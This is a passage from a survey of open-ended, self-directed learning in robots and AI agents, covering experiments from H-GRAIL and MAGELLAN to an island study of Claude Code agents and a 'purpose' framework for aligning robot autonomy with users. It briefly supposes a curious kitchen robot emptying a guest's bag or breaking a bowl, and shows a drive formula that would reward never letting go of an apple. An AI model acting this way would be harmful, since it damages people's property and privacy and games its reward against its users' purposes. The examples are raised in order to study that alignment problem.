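Romero and colleagues tested H-GRAIL on a robot arm at a table with three buttons, a cylinder and boxes. The robot could discover six goals: pressing each button, grasping the cylinder, and putting it in a square or a round box. Each of the 10 runs lasted 1,500 rounds, with up to eight trials per round. Halfway through each run, the researchers removed one button and added a round box. H-GRAIL discovered and learned the goals faster than two simpler versions, one without a separate drive to look for goals and one that couldn't choose where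 to start exploring. It also adapted better to the change and found the two box goals significantly earlier.

In the kitchen, the same mechanism could discover the wire clamp without help from the designers, because a clamp springing open changes the picture, but it could not discover airtightness, which makes no visible difference. A flickering lamp might also produce goals, although the robot measures its progress and should turn away from them once practice doesn't help. The experiment was far from open-ended, since the table offered only six goals, but it showed that one robot could discover goals, learn them in order and adapt when they changed.

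### Experiments in an artificial world

CARL, a more recent agent, sets itself goals in a simulated world whose behaviour is hard to predict. Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Experimentalist*, placed it in Lenia, a grid of cells with values between 0 and 1. At each step, every cell takes a weighted sum u of the values around it, and its own value changes by 0.1 times

φ(u) = 2 exp(−(u − μ)² / 2σ²) − 1

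The constant μ is the neighbourhood sum at which a cell grows fastest, and σ sets how much the sum can differ from μ before the cell starts to decay. A cell whose sum u equals μ gains 0.1, up to the maximum of 1, while one whose sum is far from μ loses nearly 0.1. These rules can produce solitons, compact patterns that keep their shape and often glide across the grid. A patch of random changes can make a soliton turn or spread over the whole grid, transform it into another kind, or destroy it.

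CARL samples a goal at the start of each episode, and a reward computed from that goal trains its policy. At every step, CARL can raise or lower the values in a small area of the grid, and then Lenia's rule updates the grid. *The Artificial Experimentalist* used a simple filter to judge whether CARL had made a soliton. After the world had run for 5,000 steps without interference, something had to remain, and its total value had to be below 10% of the grid's capacity.

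CARL found solitons under a wide range of Lenia rules, more often than methods based on rules of thumb, and learned to steer existing ones with few interventions. People could also guide a soliton through a maze by giving the trained agent directions, which it turned into changes to individual cells. When a person chooses the directions, CARL acts as an extrinsic agent, but it learned to follow them by practising on goals it sampled itself.

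Designers had a larger part in setting CARL's goals than H-GRAIL's. They defined the distribution from which CARL samples goals and the formula that rewards it for reaching them, but they did not need to know which solitons were possible or how to make them. An agent can therefore discover things its designers didn't foresee, even if they anticipated the kinds of goal it would pursue.

### Goals in language

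A language model can describe goals in words, which cover a far wider range than images or positions can. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, asked whether an existing model could become open-ended if it chose its own tasks. They used Qwen3-4B, a small model that could write and run code, read and write files, and keep notes in a file between runs. Before each run, it had to propose a task unless a user supplied one. They also instructed it to be curious and explore its surroundings.

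The agent chose its own tasks badly, though it solved them well. Over several runs without user input, it built a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs for recognising square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues note that such exercises are common in training data. The agent explored its files only when the instructions encouraged it to, and then often reread the same ones. Sometimes it failed to record that it had finished a task, and proposed the same task in the next run. It changed its choices when a user asked for something more novel, but it didn't save the request, so the effect soon faded. The results were most varied when it had to record each task with the actions and outcome.

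Nachkov and colleagues suggest that the model had probably never been trained to propose tasks, and that such training could help. Their observations concern one small model from 2025, without a numerical comparison, so they are weak evidence of what the much stronger models of late 2026 would choose. They do show that a model can be able to describe almost any goal and still lack a good rule for choosing one. The agent saw the output of its code, but only the model itself judged whether the task was done. The model's weights didn't change, so it kept only what it had written in its files from one run to the next.

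In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) focused on how an agent chooses its goals. Their agent used a language model with 248 million parameters in Little-Zoo, a text-based world where it could pick up objects and grow plants and animals. Each goal combined an instruction with a starting scene, and 80% of the roughly 20 million goals were impossible. For example, the agent couldn't grow a lion in a scene without water, because it needed water to obtain plants. Goals that involved growing carnivores made up 0.1% of the total.

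The researchers trained the agent on a sample of 25,000 goals. Measuring its competence at each of them with 20 attempts would take 500,000 attempts, which was the agent's entire training. MAGELLAN instead predicts competence. A second copy of the language model reads a goal and estimates the agent's chance of success, and it keeps learning from recent attempts. Progress is the absolute difference between this estimate and one from an older version of the predictor:

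progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

Because the predictor learns which goals are similar, success at growing one plant also changes its estimates for other plants.

With MAGELLAN, the agent reached at least 90% success in every category of goal. MAGELLAN was the only method to do so without goal groups defined by experts. An agent that tracked each goal separately never mastered the carnivore goals. On goals the agent hadn't practised, MAGELLAN's estimates of its success rate were off by 0.11 on average. The error was 0.09 for a method that used the experts' groups and 0.53 for separate tracking, which had no information about new goals.

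Agents with the experts' groups still learned faster than MAGELLAN. One reason is that an agent can't use progress to choose goals when it isn't progressing at any of them. It then has to try goals at random, and only one in 1,000 involves a carnivore. If it picks at random a fifth of the time, it will pick a carnivore goal this way about once in 5,000 attempts. An agent that makes these random picks among the experts' five groups, one of which contains all the impossible goals, will pick one about once in 25 attempts.

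MAGELLAN therefore helps an agent choose among a large set of goals, but it does not create the set. Little-Zoo's designers wrote the instructions and the function that checks success. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from their small models and controlled world to open-ended learning in the real world.

### Tasks with a built-in judge

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model invents programming problems and learns by solving them. Each problem involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces. The model either predicts the output from the program and input, finds an input that would make the program give a certain output, or writes a program to fit a set of examples. When the model proposes a program and an input, a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output, so the model can pose a problem without knowing the answer.

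The same model proposes and solves the problems, with a separate reward for each role. As solver, it gets 1 for a correct answer. As proposer, it gets

- 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails
- 1 − p otherwise, where p is the solver's success rate

The proposer earns a reward of 0.875 for a problem that the solver gets right in one of eight attempts, and 0.5 for one it gets right in four of eight. Unlike MAGELLAN, this rule rewards difficulty without checking whether practice helps, so it has the same weakness as the rule that favoured the bottle cap. Zhao and colleagues partly avoid the problem by accepting only programs that give the same output each time. They check this by running each program twice, so a program that simulated one coin toss would still pass half the time.

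The self-set problems led to large gains on tests written by people. A model with 7 billion parameters, already specialised in code, improved as follows:

| Average score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programming tests | 56.6 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics tests | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Overall | 40.2 | 50.4 |

The model's overall score was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. It improved in mathematics even though it had set itself only programming problems. When the starting model was Llama 3.1 8B, however, the method raised the overall score from 16.0 to 19.2, while training on human-selected problems raised it to 20.5. "Zero" refers only to this stage of training, since all the models had already learned from large amounts of text.

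### Where the problem of unanticipated tasks goes

All these agents work without a separate reward function written by designers for each goal. To that extent, they answer the objection that nobody can write a reward for a task they haven't anticipated. But each agent still needs a space of possible goals and some way to recognise success:

| System | Who fixes the goal space | Who checks success |
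|---|---|---|
| Meier and Mujika's method | The training procedure, within the observations that designers chose | The current reward network |
| H-GRAIL | The robot, from visual changes that its designers told it to notice | The robot, by comparing images |
| CARL | The designers, through the distribution of goals | A reward formula written by the designers |
| Nachkov and colleagues' agent | The language model, within its instructions and tools | The language model, informally |
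| MAGELLAN | The designers of Little-Zoo | Little-Zoo's success function |
| *Absolute Zero* | The model, within three types of problem | A Python interpreter |

Designers no longer have to specify a reward for each goal, but they still have to specify the goal space and a test for success. This is progress when one test covers many goals. Comparing images can test goals involving clamps, latches and drawers, including goals no designer anticipated. The Python interpreter covers an even wider range, because it can check an endless variety of programs that nobody has written yet, but it can check only programs. If a language model proposed "make the jar airtight" as a goal, the robot would still need a pressure gauge or some other reliable test.

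Agents can learn some of their tests for success. IMAGINE, for example, learned to recognise success from descriptions of what had happened while it explored, and other agents learn to estimate how many steps separate one state from another. These tests still depend on what the agent can observe, and IMAGINE also needs someone to provide the descriptions. Most of the tests also use only the state at a single moment, which causes the same problem as in the example of the two cleaning cloths. Colas and colleagues give the example of "jump twice", a goal the agent can check only if the state includes some record of the past.

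How much self-set goals help with an unanticipated task also depends on what the robot has practised. If it had spent the month perfecting its arrangement of cups, it would have to learn to handle the clamped jar almost from scratch.

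## Whether learning without task rewards prepares an agent for later tasks

When the household comes home, it could find out what the robot has learned by giving it jobs it has never done. Cartoni and Baldassarre (2018), in *Autonomous discovery of the goal space to learn a parameterized skill*, tested simulated agents in much this way. Each agent first tried out movements without any goal from outside. The researchers then asked it for N outcomes, picked at random from everything its movements could bring about, and scored it as

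performance = (1/N) Σ match(gᵢ, oᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the outcome they asked for, oᵢ is the outcome the agent produced, and "match" is 1 if the two are similar enough and 0 otherwise. In one experiment, the agent pushed a disc around a table and saw only images of 50 by 50 pixels. It kept a record of the outcomes it had produced, looked for one with few similar outcomes, and tried a variation of the movement that had produced it. In this way it learned to push the disc to all parts of the table. An earlier method, which explored by adding noise to known goals, made little progress with images, because a noisy image rarely shows anything the arm can achieve.

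Baldassarre's group turned the test into a competition called REAL (Robot open-Ended Autonomous Learning). The robot first has a long "intrinsic phase" without rewards, tasks or guidance, and then an "extrinsic phase" in which it has to reach goals it has never seen. Cartoni, Montella and colleagues (2020), in *REAL-X*, write the objective as

θ* = arg max over θ of E_{g∼τ} E_{π(a | s, g, θ)} [R(g)]

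The parameters θ hold what the robot has learned, τ is the distribution of goals in the extrinsic phase, and R(g) is the total reward for goal g. The robot has to find good parameters during the intrinsic phase, without access to the goals. It can rely only on the objects and the physics staying the same.

The test measures how useful the robot's knowledge is, and it lets researchers compare robots that chose to practise quite different things. But as Sigaud and colleagues point out, it does not measure open-endedness. A robot that mastered everything on the table in a day and then stopped learning would get full marks, while one that kept inventing new tunes on the pans might get no marks. The goals are new to the robot, but the test's designers knew what kinds of goal it would contain, so even a perfect score would not show that the robot could handle a task nobody had anticipated.

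### The REAL competition

In REAL, a simulated arm stands at a table with a shelf and up to three objects: a cube, a tomato can and a mustard bottle. After about 21 simulated hours of free exploration, it has 50 seconds to move the objects into each of 50 arrangements. An object that ends exactly in place scores 1, and the score halves with every 5 centimetres of error.

*REAL-2019* (Cartoni, Mannella and colleagues, 2020) reports that the first competition, in 2019, had six finalists and proved very hard. In the forum post *round 1 completed*, the organisers announced that the best score so far, 0.235, came from controllers that stood still. Random movement scored about 0.100. In many of the tests, leaving the objects alone was better than pushing them at random. AIcrowd, which hosted the competition, lists an entry with the same overall score of 0.235 on its *NeurIPS 2019* page. That entry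 scored 0.352 on goals that kept the objects flat on the table, but only 0.021 on the hardest goals, which could involve the shelf and any orientation.

Cartoni and colleagues then built their own system, REAL-X. It performs 15,000 actions in the intrinsic phase and stores the scene before and after each one. When it gets a goal, it searches for a chain of stored actions that leads from the present scene to the goal, and treats two scenes as the same if they are similar enough. They tested it in easier and harder versions of the task, with one object and a maximum score of 1:

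| What the robot perceives and controls | Random actions | Best REAL-X version |
|---|---|---|
| Object's position, with a ready-made pushing action | 0.021 | 0.216 |
| Camera images, with the pushing action | 0.021 | 0.234 |
| Camera images, with direct control of the joints | 0.038 | 0.149 |

REAL-X clearly learned something useful without task rewards. The comparison leaves out a robot that stands still, which in 2019 scored a little over twice as much as one that moved at random. At the same ratio, it would score about 0.05 in the first two rows and 0.09 in the third, still below REAL-X. But 0.234 is a low score, equivalent to leaving the object about 10 centimetres from its goal every time. The pushing action could not reach the shelf. With control of its joints, the robot learned to knock objects off the shelf but never to put one on it.

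More exploration would not have helped much, because the score rose mostly during the first 2,000 actions and levelled off at about 8,000. Cartoni and colleagues also gave the robot a curiosity network, which predicted which actions would change the scene so that the robot could try those first. The share of actions that moved the object rose from one in six to about half, yet the final score rose only from 0.222 to 0.234 with images and the pushing action. The robot needed new kinds of action, such as lifting, more than further pushes. Scores were much lower with two objects, where a REAL-X version without the curiosity network scored 0.095, against 0.060 for random actions.

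### A guarantee for any later reward

In theory, an agent can do far better than REAL-X. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an agent can explore an MDP without any reward and afterwards find a nearly optimal policy for whatever reward function it then receives, with no further exploration. Their MDP has S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. The agent works as follows:

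1. For each state and each step of the episode, it gives itself a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and learns policies that get it there as often as possible.
2. It picks among these policies at random and records what happens.
3. It uses the records to estimate the transition probabilities.
4. When a reward function arrives, it plans with these estimates.

The exploration is therefore reward-free only in the sense that the agent receives no external reward. The agent still pursues one self-set goal after another, rather like an autotelic agent with a complete list of goals.

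The agent can ignore a state if even the best policy for reaching it does so with a probability below ε/(2SH²), where S is the number of states, H is the number of steps in an episode, and ε is how far from optimal the final policy may be. With 25 states, 10 steps and an ε of 1, the agent can ignore any state it could reach less than once in 5,000 episodes on average. Ignoring these states is safe because no single step can earn more than 1, and the guarantee would fail if a rare state could have an enormous reward.

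With probability at least 1 − p, the agent succeeds for any number of reward functions after at most

c · [ H⁵S²Aι/ε² + H⁷S⁴Aι³/ε ]

episodes of exploration, where c is a constant and ι = log(SAH/(pε)). Jin and colleagues also proved that no method can avoid growth in proportion to S²AH²/ε². An agent that knows its reward function from the start needs only about SAH²/ε², so being ready for every reward costs an extra factor of S. The reason is roughly that the agent has to know, for each action in each state, how likely it is to land in each of the S states, since a later reward could depend on any of them.

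Suppose a robot moves around a square grid in four directions, and has twice as many steps when the grid is twice as wide. With ε at 1 and constants and logarithms left out, the two quantities grow like this:

| Grid | States | Steps | One known reward (SAH²/ε²) | Any later reward (S²AH²/ε²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 25 | 10 | 10,000 | 250,000 |
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 20 | 160,000 | 16 million |
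| 20 × 20 | 400 | 40 | 2.56 million | 1.02 billion |

Doubling the width multiplies the episodes by 16 for a known reward and by 64 for an unknown one. These figures are rates of growth and do not predict how long a real robot would need. Jin and colleagues' guarantee requires many more episodes, because the second term of their bound is over a million times the first for the 5 × 5 grid with an ε of 1. They call this term lower-order because it grows more slowly than the first as ε shrinks. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) presents a simpler algorithm with a better bound.

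The bigger obstacle for a kitchen robot is that the states and actions must be finite and known in advance. The agent sets itself a goal for every state, so it needs the full list. If the list contains only lid angles and whether the lid is wet, the guarantee covers every reward based on those features, but no reward for opening a wire clamp. Adding "clamp open or closed" doubles the number of states and so quadruples S². Twenty such yes-or-no features give about a million states and an S² of about a trillion. The agent also starts each episode afresh, whereas a robot in a kitchen, like the one in REAL, has to continue from wherever it left things.

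A later paper, *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020), assumes that transition probabilities depend linearly on d features of each state and action. The number of episodes needed then depends on d instead of the number of states, S, so S can be huge. But someone still has to supply the features, so the method doesn't help a designer who hasn't anticipated what later tasks will involve.

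### What skill discovery leaves out

Many practical methods learn a limited set of skills that lead to results as different from each other as possible, rather than trying to reach every state. They commonly do this by maximising the mutual information I(S; Z) between the state S the agent ends up in and the skill Z it is using. The agent scores highly if an observer could tell from that state which skill it had used.

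Eysenbach and colleagues, in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021), proved that skills learned in this way do not include an optimal policy for every reward function. A small example shows how a useful skill can go missing. Suppose the robot has four ways to treat the clamped jar, with these chances of each result:

| Method | Jar stays shut | Jar cracks | Jar opens |
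|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lift the wire fast | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Lift the wire slowly | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

Mutual information is highest, at about 1.43 bits, when the robot leaves the jar alone 37% of the time, drops it 34% of the time, lifts the wire fast 29% of the time, and never lifts it slowly. Slow lifting is left out because it adds too little variety. But if the household values an open jar at 1 and a cracked one at −5, slow lifting earns 0.8 on average and fast lifting only 0.4. The robot would have learned to drop jars, which the household doesn't want, and would not have learned to lift the wire slowly, which is the best way to open them.

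More encouragingly, Eysenbach and colleagues show that the average behaviour of the skills is the best starting point for learning when the later reward function may be the worst possible one, provided that the agent adapts in a particular way. Skill discovery may therefore be more useful as preparation for further learning than as a source of finished skills. In the example, a robot that can lift the wire fast should learn quite quickly to lift it slowly.

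### Benchmarks for unsupervised reinforcement learning

Most recent experiments treat exploration as a head start on later tasks. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) describes the usual setup, called unsupervised reinforcement learning. The agent explores for M steps without a reward function, then has N steps to use what it learned on tasks with reward functions, where N is far smaller than M. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) justifies the long first phase by dividing its steps among all the later tasks. For instance, if exploring takes 2 million steps and cuts the learning time for each task from 500,000 steps to 100,000, then after five tasks the agent has saved as many steps as it used to explore. An agent that will only ever face one such task would need fewer steps to learn it directly.

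The same paper's method, ROVER, trains an agent to cover its surroundings broadly before any task appears. This helps because the agent then often reaches a new task's goal by chance, so it has successes to learn from immediately, while an agent starting from scratch may go a long time without any. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) likewise found that agents learned a variety of later tasks faster if they had first learned to seek empowerment.

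Some methods aim to do the later task without practicing it. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) tests several of them on 16 tasks in ExORL, a benchmark of simulated bodies. The methods learn without task rewards from a fixed collection of experience in which the bodies have already done a wide range of things. This is a fair test of how well a method uses experience, but it doesn't test how well a method gathers varied experience, which was the hardest part for REAL-X.

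In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026), the agent gathers its own experience by practising goals it sets itself in small grid worlds based on XLand. The researchers then test how well it explores and adapts on new tasks. They acknowledge that their rule for turning states into goals includes an assumption about which behaviours are worth mastering, and that this assumption affects how hard it is to generalise to the later tasks. Designers of curious agents also have to choose which behaviours are worth mastering.

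### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues ran a two-phase test with agents that already knew a great deal. They gave Claude Code, a coding assistant running the model Claude Opus 4.7, a body on a simulated island. The island has 12 cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of different heights, the tallest called the Spire. If the rock lands hard enough, new cubes appear. The agent reads the name, position and shape of every object as text, and has commands to move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw.

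Thirteen agents spent 30 hours there, each on its own copy of the island. They had no task or score. They received only the message "Begin" and, each time they stopped, an automatic request to carry on doing whatever they wanted. Every hour, the researchers restored the island and restarted each agent's session, so the agent kept only what it had written in its files. The model's weights never changed. The agents climbed, stacked cubes, laid out clocks and constellations on the ground, bowled with the rock and ran experiments on the island's physics. Eight of them reached the top of the Spire.

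The researchers then gave each agent one hour on a fresh island for each of four tasks, and compared it with 13 copies that had never been there and whose notes were blank:

| Task | After 30 hours | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two, at most 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two, at most 6 |
| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
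| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar heights, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Similar heights, all above 4 blocks |

The experienced agents did better on three of the four tasks. The exception was building a tall tower, perhaps because an hour is long enough to learn this from scratch. The inexperienced agents did learn during the test, and one of them discovered that the rock makes cubes and then finished five towers.

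The comparison shows that 30 hours of self-chosen activity is better preparation than none, but not that it is better than 30 hours of practice on assigned tasks, because no group of agents did that. The agents also had advantages that REAL-X lacked. They didn't have to work out from pixels what an object is or learn how to grip one, and the model already contained information about what a tower is.

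### Learning from notes, including false ones

Since the weights stayed the same, whatever the agents learned had to be in their notes. Cloos and colleagues checked this by deleting every mention of one piece of knowledge from an agent's notes, then running the edited and unedited versions five times on each task. The island starts with enough cubes for two five-block towers, so an agent has to know about the rock to build more. Without its notes on the rock, one agent built two towers on average instead of six, and its other scores did not change.

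Some notes were harmful. One agent had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers deleted this note, the agent built significantly taller towers. Another agent recorded as "verified" that jumping barely lifted it off the ground, and advised itself not to waste time on climbing. It spent most of its 30 hours making pictures out of cubes and never got onto a raised platform, either then or during the tests, although other agents regularly jumped onto platforms. A false belief like this can persist because an agent that has stopped jumping won't discover that jumping works.

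The edits are good evidence that particular notes caused particular results. But they cover only three agents, which the researchers selected, and each set of five runs retests a single set of notes. The edits therefore can't show how often 30 hours of exploration leaves an agent with a belief that does more harm than good.

### A technique the designers didn't know about

A block thrown straight up from the ground at full speed can't reach the top of the Spire. Several agents found that a block thrown in mid-jump goes much higher because it also takes on the speed of the jump. One of them reasoned that a throw on the way down should therefore fall short, and found that it did. After the researchers deleted the mid-jump throw from one agent's notes, the agent took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire, up from 60 seconds. In the other task, however, it got more objects onto the Spire than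 before, probably because it went back to placing them by hand, which is slower but more reliable.

Cloos and colleagues had planned for agents to discover the rock's effect, but they did not know that the island allowed this throw. When it wrote the island's program, an AI coding assistant had added the rule without being told to. The agents therefore learned something useful that nobody had set out to teach them, which is much of what people hope for from open-ended learning. The task was not quite unanticipated, however, because all four tasks came from the researchers, who could easily measure the results, and not from someone with a new question, such as whether a jar is airtight.

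### Whether the island agents learned without reward

During the 30 hours, no person, program or formula rewarded the agents. Most work on curiosity is less strict, since the agent still computes a bonus for novelty or progress. So an agent can gain knowledge that helps with later tasks without receiving any reward while it learns.

But before the island study, the model's developers had trained it on human writing and with reinforcement learning, and its habits of trying things out, testing guesses and taking notes presumably came from that training. The training played much the same role as evolution does in Singh and colleagues' account of animals. The island study therefore provides little evidence about whether an agent could become a good explorer without ever having received a reward.

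The researchers also gave each agent a file describing its character, which included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." To test the effect of this description, they ran five more agents without the file and with much shorter instructions. These agents took up about the same range of activities. The researchers did not compare the two groups' scores on the four tasks, so the description may have made the agents learn more from what they did. The five agents also still had note templates with instructions to record techniques that would be useful later, which is a fairly strong hint about how to spend the time.

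The choice of model seems to have mattered more than the description. Five agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five running Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had the full description of themselves as curious, but did far fewer kinds of things in their 30 hours. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, and as a group the GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their files than the Claude agents did.

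## Directing self-chosen learning towards human purposes

The agents on the simulated island could throw rocks all day without doing any harm. A robot that spends a month alone in a real kitchen might find a guest's bag on a chair. If it seeks novelty, it has a reason to empty the bag, because it has never seen what is inside. It could also learn a lot about a porcelain bowl by dropping it, but the bowl would break.

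Curiosity can waste a robot's time even when it does no damage. Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025) point out in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* that a robot that pursues everything interesting in a limited time gains only shallow knowledge of many things, including some its users don't need. A safe playground like the one Cloos and colleagues call for would protect the bag and the bowl, but it wouldn't lead the robot to practise opening jars instead of arranging cups.

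Gianluca Baldassarre, Richard Duro and others use the term "autonomy-alignment problem" for the problem of letting a robot choose for itself what to learn while ensuring that what it learns serves people's practical aims and respects their values. They propose the purpose framework as a solution.

### Purposes, desires and goals

A purpose is what a designer or user wants the robot to learn, do or avoid, whatever the setting. The framework defines a purpose exactly using a purpose space, made up of the features that matter to the user, and a utility function, which gives each point in that space a number, for example from 0 to 1. The purpose is the set of points whose utility isn't zero. Negative utility can mark things to avoid, such as an open private bag.

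A desire is the robot's internal representation of something worth bringing about. Designers build in some desires, called needs, such as keeping the battery charged, not hurting anyone or gaining knowledge. The robot acquires others, called missions, while it operates. A mission usually represents a user's purpose, although a robot might also create one because it helps with another desire. If an alignment function f matches each point m of the mission to a point in the purpose space, the mission inherits its utility from the purpose:

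U_mission(m) = U_purpose(f(m))

A goal is the set of observations that satisfy a purpose or a desire in a particular setting. The user and the robot have different senses, so their goals are different sets of observations. The purpose, desire and goals are aligned in that setting if the same physical states satisfy both the user and the robot.

### Sorting fruit in two kitchens

Suppose a user wants fruit sorted from vegetables. The purpose space has two dimensions, the share of the fruit that is in a container and the number of vegetables in that container. The utility equals the share of the fruit if the container has no vegetables, and 0 otherwise. The purpose applies in any kitchen because it isn't defined in terms of specific objects such as apples or baskets.

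The robot starts in a kitchen with a basket, two red apples and two brown onions. It acquires the mission "red things in the container and nothing else" from the user's reactions. The mission's utility is the share of the red things that are inside the container. The robot then moves to a kitchen with a paper bag, a red apple, a green pear, a red radish and a potato. Each kitchen allows 16 arrangements because each of the four items is either in the container or out of it.

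| | First kitchen | Second kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Contents that satisfy the user | Either apple, or both | The apple, the pear, or both |
| Contents that satisfy the robot | Either apple, or both | The apple, the radish, or both |
| Arrangements in common | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The robot is perfectly aligned in the first kitchen, so no test there would reveal its mistake. In the second kitchen, the arrangement it ranks highest, the apple with the radish, is useless to the user. The framework allows for such partial alignment, and its developers suggest measuring the overlap. They also prove conditions under which alignment holds, but a robot still has to find out whether its user meant fruit or red objects.

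This robot has failed to match its desire to the purpose. If it had understood "fruit" but not recognised a paper bag as a container, it would have failed to ground its desire in a goal. Even with the right goal, it might have to choose between sorting fruit and recharging, and it would need the skill to pick up a pear. The framework separates these problems so researchers can work on each one.

### From a request to a drive

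*From Language to Drives* (Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, 2026) describes a way to match a robot's desires to a user's purposes. One language model questions the user until the user confirms that it has understood the purpose. Another turns the agreed purpose into a list of weighted missions. A third writes a formula for each mission's drive, a number that measures the mission's urgency and falls to zero when the robot has fulfilled the mission. The robot still has to learn how to reduce its drives.

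The researchers wrote 45 vague requests, 15 for each of three jobs: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders into baskets and stacking cylinders by size. They scored how closely the first model's description matched the meaning of a full description of the job, with 1 for identical meaning. The vague requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Showing the model a picture of the intended result helped, but only dialogue with the user brought consistently high scores. The dialogue took an average of three rounds with a picture and 4.5 without one.

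General knowledge could sometimes not have replaced the dialogue. Nobody would guess from "sort the cylinders" that the job was to put the red cylinder in the green basket and the blue one in the yellow basket.

An expert then judged the drives and found those for stacking invalid in 6 of 15 cases, mostly because the purpose was still ambiguous after the dialogue. An ambiguous purpose often produced different drives when the researchers ran the models again, so they suggest that the robot should ask more questions when the drives differ between runs.

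Even a clear purpose can produce drives that don't quite fit it. For "red apple on the right, green apple on the left", the models wrote formulas for four drives, where x and y are positions on the table:

| Mission | How large the drive is | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the red apple | 1 if the gripper is empty, plus the distances in x and in y from the robot's hand to the red apple | 0.2 |
| Put the red apple on the right | The amount by which the red apple's x falls short of 0.5 | 0.4 |
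| Hold the green apple | 1 if the gripper is empty, plus the same two distances to the green apple | 0.6 |
| Put the green apple on the left | The amount by which the green apple's x exceeds 0.5 | 0.8 |

Suppose both apples are in the right places, with the red one at x = 0.7, the green one at x = 0.3 and the same y for both. The weighted sum of the drives is 0.08 if the robot is still holding the green apple, and rises to 0.88 if it lets go. A robot that minimised the sum would therefore never let go of the apple. The weights are meant to put the missions in order, so a robot that completed them one at a time would avoid this problem. Still, the example shows how easily a drive can reward an intermediate step more than the final result.

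Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues also tested the whole system in simulation and on a physical robot. The robot had to put a red cylinder in a box, and press a green button if the cylinder was out of reach. Over ten runs of 50 trials, it consistently succeeded in three or four steps, close to the minimum possible. This is good evidence that drives written by a language model can guide a robot, though the task required very few steps.

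### Exploring what the purpose makes relevant

A purpose can also cover a whole class of tasks, which is more useful when nobody knows which task will come up. Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre gave a simulated arm the purpose "learn to manipulate blue objects" or the same for green ones. A language model picked the relevant objects from a list of those in view, and the arm started its exploration near one of them. Its reward had three equally weighted parts:

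- the disagreement among several models predicting what would happen next, as a measure of novelty
- 1 if the gripper was within 15 centimetres of a relevant object
- 1 if it had raised the object by at least 5 centimetres

The researchers then tested the arm on 24 goals, each given as an image. With the relevant cube, it did significantly better than two curious agents without a purpose. It learned to put the cube in a box, which the other two had not begun to learn. It did somewhat worse with the other cube.

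However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the purpose. An arm has to lift a cube to put it in a box, and neither of the other agents was rewarded for lifting anything. An agent rewarded for lifting any cube would have been a fairer comparison. A reward for lifting would help less with the wire clamp. A purpose such as "learn to handle things that store food" could lead the kitchen robot to the jar without anyone mentioning clamps, but the reward would then teach it to pick up the jar, not open it.

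Grounding a purpose can also require steps that have no value in themselves. *Autonomous Generation of Sub-goals for Lifelong Learning in Robots* (2025) describes an experiment in which a robot has to weigh a piece of fruit to find out whether to accept it. Neither arm reaches the whole table, so the robot sometimes has to pass the fruit from one gripper to the other. A robot that valued only fruit in the right basket would need to discover weighing and passing as sub-goals. The robot in the experiment had an easier start because it already had actions such as "pick fruit" and "test fruit".

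### Choosing between desires

The framework offers two ways to settle conflicts between desires. In a hard hierarchy, the robot satisfies some desires completely before it considers others, so that avoiding damage always comes before cleaning. Alternatively, the robot can combine its desires into one overall utility, with priorities that change with the circumstances. For example, safety could count for more when children are in the room.

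If the robot combines its desires into a single score, it may still open the guest's bag. If it loses 5 points for opening the bag and gains 1 for curiosity for each unfamiliar object inside, a bag with six such objects is worth opening. Under a hard hierarchy, where leaving the bag shut always outranks curiosity, the robot never opens it, however much is inside. But if avoiding breakages had the same absolute priority, and every movement near the shelves carried a tiny risk of breaking something, the robot would have to stand still.

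A strict hierarchy also can't be represented by a single reward number, because it breaks the continuity condition that Bowling and colleagues showed a reward function must meet. Under such a hierarchy, leaving the fruit unsorted and the bag shut is better than any gamble with even a slight chance of opening the bag, however likely the gamble is to get the fruit sorted.

Romero, Bellas and Duro's earlier paper, *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design of Purpose*, addressed this problem. But neither the cylinder experiment nor the cube experiment included a conflict between a mission and a safety need. Both experiments belong to PILLAR-Robots, a European project that plans to demonstrate purposeful robots in real applications, according to CORDIS, the European Union's research database. Such robots will have to handle these conflicts.

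### Whether a purpose is an external reward

A purpose is much like an external reward. It comes from the user and usually concerns the world, not the robot's knowledge. The robot can also turn it into rewards, such as 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. In one of the framework's scenarios, the user says "Robot: well done!" to tell the robot that it has succeeded, much as SAIL's trainer pressed the "good" button.

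The main difference is that a purpose isn't tied to one task or setting. The fruit purpose gives different goals, and so different reward functions, in the two kitchens, without anyone having to write either function. It also specifies what matters before any reward arrives, so the robot can practise in advance. A robot with missions is in this respect a teachable agent, since people influence the goals it generates for itself.

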